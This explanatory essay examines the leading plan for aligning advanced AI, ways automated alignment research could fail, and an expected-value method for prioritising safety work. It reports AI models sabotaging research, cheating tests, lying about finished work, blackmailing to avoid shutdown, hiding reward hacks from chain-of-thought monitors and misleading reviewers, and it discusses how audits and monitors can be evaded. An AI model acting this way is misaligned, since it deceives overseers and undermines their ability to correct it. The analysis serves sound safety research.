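# Valuing AI safety work by what it is worth if the leading alignment plan fails

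## What is the leading plan for aligning advanced AI?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want. It is a branch of AI safety, the field that works to prevent serious harm from AI. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes alignment in *An Alien Mind* as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Alignment concerns a system's aims, not its skill. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out that an aligned system might be too stupid to succeed, and that a system could also be aligned with a ruthless scammer.

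*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to misalignment, defines it as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work.) The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, to include even a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct. For example, a model is misaligned if it gives a confident answer it knows to be wrong and gets it past human checkers. If it overloads a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, that is a mistake, which ordinary safety engineering can deal with.

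To build a modern AI model, developers pretrain a neural network on an enormous body of text and then fine-tune it towards the behaviour they want. In training from human feedback, people grade or compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. In training from AI feedback, another model does the grading, usually against written principles. Pachocki considers this kind of training very effective in the average case but brittle, because a model can encounter situations that its training did not cover.

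Developers also check the models they have made. Safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, often by trying hard to provoke such behaviour. Interpretability research studies what happens inside the network, in the hope of learning why the model produced an answer.

All this gets harder as models improve, because a person who cannot tell a good output from a bad one cannot grade it. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. They see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

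### The plan, step by step

The leading plan, which the leading AI companies broadly share, is to align AI by training, testing and correcting models, and then to hand a growing share of alignment research to AI systems.

For the first half, the most explicit account is Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on the research blog of the company that makes the Claude models. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The procedure runs as follows:

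1. Pretrain a base model.
2. Fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest, with human and AI feedback.
3. Audit it at several points along the way with many methods at once, including interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behaviour.
4. If a sign of misalignment turns up, look for the immediate cause in the training logs, the data or earlier versions of the model.
5. Rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change it, and train again.
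6. Repeat until the audits find nothing more. If the same failures keep coming back, change plans and try to explain why alignment looks out of reach.
7. Release the model in earnest, inside and outside the company, and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign means going back to step 4.

A small version of this had already happened. Evaluators found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic adjusted the fine-tuning, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

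The essay rests on the hypothesis that the loop will probably settle after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that comes through it will very probably be aligned. The author does not claim to know this, and largely gives up on principled, high-confidence arguments for safety, because a real science of alignment could take many years. With strong competition and little regulation, developers cannot count on having that much time. The hypothesis concerns systems at about the level of human experts, and the author expects both parts of it to start failing for systems well above that level.

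In the second half of the plan, expert-level models, once aligned, would help work out how to align their stronger successors. This idea is older than the bumpers essay. According to Transformer, an OpenAI team set out in 2023 to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Jan Leike, who co-led that team and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks this is a much easier problem than aligning a superintelligence directly.

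Joe Carlsmith, another Anthropic researcher, gives the fullest argument for it in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He argues that an aligned expert-level AI researcher is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher, and its help would speed up the remaining work. People may be able to build only the researcher, in which case they would need its help to build the superintelligence. His underlying worry is that if AI does the work of making AI more capable while safety work depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans will run out of time.

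Carlsmith distinguishes this milestone from what he calls "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play any meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. An automated researcher can be as good as the best human experts while people still check its work. The leading plan moves toward hand-off, but its supporters need not agree on how far to go.

Google DeepMind's plan relies less on automated alignment research. Shah and colleagues think developers should automate this research when feasible, but as a way to speed the work up "rather than as the primary aim". Their plan starts with what they call amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge who would otherwise have missed them. The developer then trains the model on these better judgements and searches for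 more situations that need them. A second line of defence is meant to limit the damage if the model turns out misaligned anyway.

OpenAI is the least reserved of the three about handing alignment work over to AI. Pachocki says the company's first priority is building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem". The companies disagree about how central this hand-over should be, but they share the cycle of training, testing and correction, and all expect AI to do more of the safety work as it improves.

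### How far the hand-over had gone by late 2026

In automated alignment research, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor) do alignment research with less and less human involvement. Much of the evidence on it is about AI research in general, since the same agents do both.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI now aims to build a full automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, though this measures running time rather than results. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least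 one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes much the same division of labour. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, but that people kept a clear advantage in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

Two Anthropic experiments bear on alignment research itself. In one, in April 2026, the company gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This stands in for humans supervising a superintelligence, a topic known as scalable oversight (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). A score of 0% meant that the stronger model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers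 reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

The later experiment was closer to the everyday work of the plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception, flattery of the user, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and received a score. The top-scoring methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents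 had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had contributed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

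Those failures all had benchmarks already, so the agents could tell when they were making progress. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work into running experiments, doing conceptual research on what developers should aim for and how they would measure it, and directly making a particular system more aligned. He finds experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. The successes so far are in experiments and in fixes that a benchmark can score, so they are weak evidence about how well agents would do conceptual research, where an agent's errors could more easily mislead the people relying on it.

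Meanwhile, the systems that need aligning are arriving faster. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up, according to the summary in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right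 now*, thinks it already has.

These figures measure progress in capability and do not show that alignment research has sped up as much. OpenAI says it cannot assume safety will keep pace. Pachocki thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### What has to be true for the plan to work

A plan made of successive steps works only if every step does. The 2026 post *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* applies this to Google's April 2025 document, which its author considers the best of the companies' plans, and draws out eight conditions:

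1. AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Someone can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Evaluations bring out dangerous capabilities where they exist.
5. Developers can align the AI that helps with alignment research, or can easily spot its misalignment, or can use it safely without aligning it.
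6. Google will spend enough of its computing power on alignment research when more profitable uses are available.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to human survival.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

Several of these conditions look likely on their own. But if each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. At 95% each, the figure is 66%. The real conditions are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly small doubts add up.

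The post is somewhat hard on Google. It treats using AI to bootstrap alignment as a requirement, whereas Shah and colleagues say only that their approach "may involve" AI taking on more of the safety work. The second line of defence also gives the plan some room for failure, as the post acknowledges before asking for more plans whose parts depend on different conditions.

Still, the way the conditions depend on each other is worrying. Google explicitly assumes continuity, meaning that capabilities will not leap ahead of the computing power and research effort going in, but this doesn't limit how fast they advance in calendar time. The pace of progress could therefore double, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, without violating condition 1, but condition 2 would become harder to meet. Google's answer to a shortage of time is to let AI do more of the safety work, which is when conditions 5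 to 8 start to matter.

### Four possible worlds

Nobody yet knows whether all these conditions hold. One way to reason without knowing is to describe the worlds we might be in and ask what would help in each.

In the *easy world*, the leading plan works with the effort it would get anyway, while in the *middle world* it works only if people do extra safety research. The bumpers essay mainly addresses what Anthropic calls "intermediate-difficulty" scenarios, where alignment is tractable but not trivial. These scenarios are close to the middle world.

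The plan fails in the other two worlds. In a *noticed failure*, people know of the failure in time to act. Step 6 of the bumpers procedure allows for this, since a model that keeps failing its audits in the same way is a reason to change plans. In an *unnoticed failure*, the evidence seems to show that the plan has succeeded.

The bumpers essay also describes how a failure could go unnoticed. Each time developers catch a problem, adjust the training and try again, they select a little for models whose problems their audits cannot catch. After enough rounds, a model that passes may be aligned, or it may be the first misaligned one that the audits missed. The essay says it is plausible that developers with a full set of excellent and varied audits could repeat this loop thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three audits and some bad luck, a handful of rounds might be enough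 to produce a misaligned model that passes.

An unnoticed failure therefore looks like the easy or middle world to the people in it, because in all three worlds the audits find no problems and the hand-over goes ahead. The same misaligned model could lead to a noticed or an unnoticed failure, depending on how good the audits are.

Different kinds of safety work compete for the same few researchers and the same money, and the value of each depends on which of these four worlds we are in. A better way to fine-tune models and a legal power to halt their development, for example, would not be useful in the same worlds. How much is each kind of safety work worth in each world?

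## How could the plan fail, and what evidence bears on it?

The value of safety work if the plan fails depends a good deal on how it fails. If developers know their methods do not work, a legal power to halt development could be decisive. If they wrongly believe their methods work, nobody will use that power, and a better audit would be worth much more.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute name three ways automated alignment research could go wrong: the research agents sabotage it, nobody finds a solution and people know it, or undetected errors make a misaligned system look safe. In their model, they largely assume that developers carry out the research programme and that new AI systems resemble the old ones closely enough for the research to apply. The plan could also fail if either assumption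 is false.

| Way to fail | What people see | Which world |
|---|---|---|
| Research agents sabotage the work | Normal-looking research | Unnoticed failure, unless someone catches the agents in time |
| Nobody finds a solution | Audits that keep turning up problems | Noticed failure |
| Errors go undetected | Convincing evidence of safety | Unnoticed failure |
| Developers do not carry the plan out | Skipped or unfinished safety work | Noticed failure, if there is still time to act |
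| AI comes to be built in a way the methods do not fit | Tools that break, or tools that only seem to work | Either |

### Sabotage, dead ends, haste and new designs

An agent needs both the inclination to sabotage alignment research and the skill to get past its reviewers. Anthropic has published some evidence of the inclination, in test transcripts where models covertly sabotaged an AI laboratory's research because they objected to the experiment. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. The transcripts are poor evidence of the skill, because the researchers caught these models. Successful sabotage would be especially damaging because the plan uses each generation of AI to check the next, so one compromised generation would put all later checks in doubt.

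The bumpers procedure already allows for nobody finding a solution. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that no general solution exists. As part of his case, he cites a proof that checking whether a simple neural network satisfies an alignment property on every possible input is "NP-hard", which means that no known method stays practical as the network grows. For architectures that can run any program, the problem is undecidable, so no procedure can always give the right answer.

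Großmann grants that these are worst-case results, which leave open the possibility of checking particular systems for particular properties. They also matter less to the leading plan than they may seem to, because the companies hope to make misalignment improbable rather than offer a proof that covers every input. A theorem about certainty does not show how improbable they can make it.

Developers could also have a workable plan and not carry it out. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point to one reason. In their experiments, AI agents doing research could try hundreds of ideas because each trial was short. Harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, and a company would have to choose between waiting for it to catch up and going ahead anyway.

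Outsiders can't easily judge how a company would choose. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, observes that Anthropic's public safety roadmap, which is meant to set out some of its highest-priority goals, contains no goal for alignment. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic publishes a lot of alignment research. People inside a company would normally know that they had skipped the work, so this is a noticed failure, but noticing helps little if it happens too late to act. A company in a hurry might also lower its standard of evidence until the work looks finished, and then the failure would go unnoticed.

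Finally, changes in the technology could make models harder to monitor. Much of today's monitoring depends on a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. The Information, as quoted in the post *anthropic has some alignment problems*, reported that OpenAI is using a technique called recurrent depth, which can make this written reasoning a less faithful guide to what the model is doing. Recurrent depth generally means passing information through the same layers of a network several times, so more of the work happens before any text appears. The post adds that nobody has yet observed this to be a problem in OpenAI's Astra model.

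The same design change could make monitoring fail with or without anyone noticing. Everyone would know that the monitors had stopped working if the written reasoning turned into gibberish. But if the text stayed fluent while the actual reasoning happened elsewhere, the monitors would keep reporting no problems.

### How honest research could still give the wrong answer

Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and ask what could go wrong if the research agents are not "scheming", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They imagine a numbered series of AI agents. Agent 0 is not scheming. Agent N works with human researchers to study Agent N+1, and together they produce an *overall safety assessment*, which is a calibrated estimate of

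P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

"Calibrated" means that such assessments are right about 95% of the time when they give a probability of 95%. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. People hand over more of the work as N grows.

An assessment like this requires doing tasks that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success, as a mathematical proof does, and "fuzzy" if it does not. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to check. Most people would struggle to define a bus, but they can tell whether a photograph contains one. The difficult tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and the paper concentrates on two of these.

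One difficulty is deciding what a test result means. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so researchers have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network, and weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. They must then judge how much a good result on a stand-in reveals about the real system. Capability researchers mostly avoid this problem because they can directly measure what they want.

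The other is combining pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Suppose Agent N writes ten papers, each giving some reason to think Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make a strong case. But all ten may assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. If that theory has a one in ten chance of being wrong, an eleventh paper that assumes it will not reduce that chance.

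The assessment could be badly overconfident even if each of the ten papers is correct within its stated uncertainty. Some connections between the papers will be hard to spot, and they can change suddenly. For example, if Agent N+1 learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once. The developer could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would make the results easier to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice.

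Scientists also make mistakes like these, and science usually recovers. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists could hold this mistaken belief for decades without serious harm, but in alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

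So far the argument applies to human researchers as much as to AI. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI-made errors to be harder to catch:

- Developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of. Where the judges have blind spots, the errors that remain will tend to fall in them.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
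- Copies of an agent share their weights, data and training, so they are more likely than a group of people to make the same mistake.
- Agents can produce more research than people have time to review properly.
- The solution for a superintelligence might depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

The errors could also compound. People now design most of the measures that agents try to improve. Once agents design the measures too, a hidden flaw in a measure will affect all the research that uses it.

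### Where this argument is strong and where it is a guess

The point about approval is the most secure. If people reward work that looks right to them, and they are systematically wrong about some of it, the rewards will not remove the errors they cannot see. This is true even if the agent has no bad intentions and is not especially capable.

The paper also cites evidence that current models produce misleading work under pressure. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These rates are high, but they count behaviour the developers could detect, so they are weak evidence of how much misleading work gets past a careful reviewer.

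The comparison with human researchers is more of a guess. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written and human-written alignment research, and say only that it "could be the case" that the AI research contains more. Some features of AI research could also make it easier to review. Agents can leave complete logs of their work, a reviewer can easily rerun the experiments, and a model from another company can check the results. Whether these advantages outweigh the five disadvantages is an empirical question.

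Another judgement is how much developers can learn from weaker systems. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, and that the plan's supporters hope to keep the gap between one agent and the next small. If the gap is small enough, a tendency to deceive should show up while the model is still bad at deceiving. The plan is in trouble if models become good at hiding a problem before anyone notices it. No experiment on today's models can settle which will happen first, but catching problems early over several generations of models would be some reassurance.

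The paper gives no probability for undetected errors. It makes a good case that they could make the plan fail even if everyone acts in good faith, but its case that they probably will is weaker.

Two remedies might help, but neither is ready. Developers could train agents on related tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but they would need a way to tell whether it had. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate it in front of a human judge. Existing methods of this kind have no good way to combine the easier judgements when they depend on each other.

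Bowkis and colleagues also suggest ways to test their concern. In one, a team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team uses AI to help find them. Results from that experiment would be more useful than further argument about whose errors are harder to see.

### What AI researchers did with ten known failures

The most encouraging evidence on the other side comes from the August 2026 experiments, in which teams of Claude agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten known alignment failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked this task partly to avoid the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a fix works.

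Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

For example, a model that rises from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these figures, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. They never saw the test questions. The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

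To guard against cheating, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and a monitor checked the code against the paper. The rules prohibited using benchmark data or copying from a stronger model. One more benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from the agents throughout.

The best methods improved scores on the hidden benchmarks and also beat the untrained models on almost every version of an automated audit, in which another AI holds a conversation designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the improvement did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to work with, so the success depended on people having already built several good tests for each failure.

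In two later comparisons on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Running the agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

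On three of the seven failures, though, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. An experienced researcher might well have fixed that after a trial run, but the humans did not get one. In a more informative comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. The agents did not seem to need an expert to choose their direction, at least on problems this well defined.

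Most of the work used small models (roughly two to seven billion parameters). In an early trial much closer to the real plan, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, by creating training data for it. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

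This result is impressive for so little data, but it probably overstates the agent's success. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The two models were also nearly equal in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general AI capability index, so the trial is only a modest test of whether a weaker system can align a stronger one. The early version had also already received some alignment-related training.

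The monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In 10 it built training data to imitate the benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step (some attempts involved more than one of these). None of the confirmed cheats became a reported method.

The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, approved their code and confirmed the suspected cases, so any blind spot in that model could have affected all three jobs. Chen and colleagues say these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

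They also acknowledge other limits. The benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. Nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas than the 28 participants. If a failure is new or very rare, there may be no benchmark for the agents to improve on.

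The experiments are good evidence that AI can take over much of the work of fixing known problems, so the plan is less likely to fail for lack of researchers. They do much less to reduce the concern about undetected errors, because they only covered failures that someone had thought to measure.

### When a correction hides the problem

Two other findings from 2026 concern the first half of the plan, in which developers find a fault and train it away. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers returned to a problem from the previous year, when models in fictional dilemmas had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

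Showing the model about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

The researchers also trained on a quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. In a separate experiment, training a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

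Some alignment training carries over to situations that look nothing like the training data, which is encouraging for the leading plan. However, training on near-copies of a test reduced measured misalignment on that test but not on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while doing little to reduce it.

This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released. The model had trained on such near-copies and almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic knew this only because it had other tests, and with the blackmail test alone it would have had good reason to think the problem was solved.

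Google reported a similar effect on written reasoning. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought as well. A shortcut here means "reward hacking": getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng quotes gives these figures:

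| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it was improving, while its solutions were getting worse. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often, which suggests the penalty was the cause. The penalized model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so reading its reasoning remained useful, though less reliable.

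The result fits two 2025 papers that Großmann cites to argue that training against a monitor of written reasoning can encourage concealment. Developers who know this can still train that way by accident. According to the post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), Anthropic did so in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It was at least the company's second such incident.

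In both cases, a developer's correction damaged the tool that would have shown whether the correction had worked. Both developers found out because they had an independent measure to compare with. Failures are more likely to go unnoticed as developers have fewer such measures.

### Why estimates of failure stay far apart

Informed people disagree widely about the plan's chances. Anthropic's bumpers essay is fairly hopeful, at least about systems up to the level of human experts. In a statement Großmann quotes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls extinction "a live possibility" and wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment. Großmann himself doubts that anyone can solve it once and for all.

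Some of this disagreement is about what counts as failure. The chance that the leading plan fails is different from the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, because people might notice the failure and stop. Someone could think the plan will probably fail and still be fairly optimistic, if they expect the failure to be obvious. An estimate of extinction risk therefore can't be used as an estimate of how likely the plan is to fail.

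The evidence is also slow to change anyone's mind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Both optimists and pessimists would therefore expect a clean audit.

As a made-up example, suppose an aligned model passes an audit 95% of the time, and a misaligned model that is good at hiding its misalignment passes 80% of the time. After a pass, an optimist who put the probability of misalignment at 10% should lower it to about 9%, and a pessimist who put it at 60% should lower it to about 56%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree almost as much as before. More audits would bring them closer only if the audits don't share the same weaknesses.

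Better tests could narrow the gap, but the systems are changing while researchers develop them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave people exposed. Funders and researchers face much the same dilemma. They must decide what to work on now, without an agreed probability that the plan will fail or that anyone will notice in time if it does.

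## How is the value of safety work calculated across possible worlds?

People who disagree about whether the leading plan will fail can still agree on how much a piece of work would help if it did. It is therefore useful to estimate separately how likely each possible world is and how much the work would improve the outcome there, which is its *conditional value*. The *expected value* of the work is the average of its conditional values, weighted by the probability of each world:

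EV(a) = Σ P(w) × [G(a, w) − G(0, w)].

Here a is the piece of work and P(w) is the probability of world w. G(a, w) is the chance of a good outcome in that world if someone does the work, and G(0, w) is the chance if nobody does. The sum is over all worlds. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources on AI risk, also separates a scenario's probability from the expected impact within it, which it calls "leverage".

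The formula comes from expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Suppose there is a 60% chance of rain. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The walker should take it, because taking it has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has one of 4. If getting wet is instead worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and walking dry without it 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 to 4. Similarly, decisions about safety work depend on how much more each kind of work helps in one world than in another, not just on which world it helps more in.

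Choosing the highest expected value is a contested rule when nobody agrees on the probabilities, but the main alternatives need the same conditional values.

The theory also requires the worlds to be outside the chooser's control. Safety work can easily break this condition, because a good test might turn an unnoticed failure into a noticed one. The simplest fix is to define each world by what would happen without the extra work. A world with an unnoticed failure is then one where people would miss the failure without the test, and a test that exposes it counts as a gain in that world.

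Four worlds are very few compared with the number of possible futures. In a post on scenario planning, Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy group, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that lists 14 uncertain features of the future. Their possible values combine into more than 15 million scenarios, too many for anyone to estimate a gain for each. But judging one feature at a time can also mislead. For example, a longer wait for AGI may look safer in general, while a shorter one could be better if alignment turns out to be easy. Using four worlds keeps the arithmetic manageable but treats quite different futures as the same.

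### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each row represents the same amount of extra money and labour, and each entry is the change in the chance of a good outcome, in percentage points.

| Extra work | Easy world (35%) | Middle world (25%) | Noticed failure (20%) | Unnoticed failure (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of the leading research | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity to halt AI development | −0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
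| Independent tests for hidden failure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Emergency response | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The example assumes that no realistic amount of extra research would rescue the plan if it fails, whether or not anyone notices the failure. The capacity to halt helps most when the failure is noticed, and tests help most when it is not. The capacity to halt does slight harm in the easy world because someone might use it needlessly. Emergency response (preparation to limit the damage from a serious incident) helps a little in three of the four worlds.

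People often confuse three quantities that follow from these numbers:

| Extra work | Value given failure | Value given failure × probability of failure (0.40) | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the leading research | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Capacity to halt AI development | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Independent tests for hidden failure | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Emergency response | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.525 |

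The capacity to halt is worth 5 in one kind of failure and 0 in the other. The two kinds are equally likely, so its average value given failure is 2.5. Failure has a probability of 40%, so this contributes 1.00 to the total. The easy world subtracts 0.175 and the middle world adds 0.125, which brings the total to 0.95.

Doing more of the leading research is the worst option if the plan fails but the best one overall. Ranking the options by their value given failure in effect treats failure as certain. Multiplying by the probability of failure corrects that, but still ignores what the work does when the plan succeeds. For example, halting leads testing by 0.40 in the middle column of figures but by only 0.10 in the total, because testing also gains 0.25 in the middle world.

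### How likely failure must be to change the ranking

Let f be the total probability of failure. Keep the easy and middle worlds in their ratio of 7 to 5, and the two failures equally likely. The expected values of research and of a capacity to halt are then

research = (1 − f) × (5/12) × 4 ≈ 1.67(1 − f)

halting = (1 − f) × [(7/12) × (−0.5) + (5/12) × 0.5] + f × 2.5 ≈ −0.08(1 − f) + 2.5f.

The two values are equal when 1.75(1 − f) = 2.5f, which gives f = 1.75/4.25, or about 41%. The example started at 40%, just below that point.

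An optimist who puts the probability of failure, f, at 10% would value research at 1.50 and halting at about 0.18. A pessimist who puts it at 60% would value them at about 0.67 and 1.47. The two can accept every entry in the table and still want to fund opposite things, so they should argue about f rather than the merits of halting.

The split between noticed and unnoticed failure matters just as much. With the total chance of failure still at 40%, moving one percentage point from unnoticed to noticed failure makes halting worth as much as research. Moving five points the other way lowers the value of halting to 0.70 and makes the tests worth as much as research. An estimate of the overall chance of failure is therefore not enough to choose among these options.

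### A warning is only useful if someone can act on it

The 3 points for independent tests depend on whether someone responds to the results, which the table doesn't include. Without a response, a test doesn't change the outcome of an unnoticed failure.

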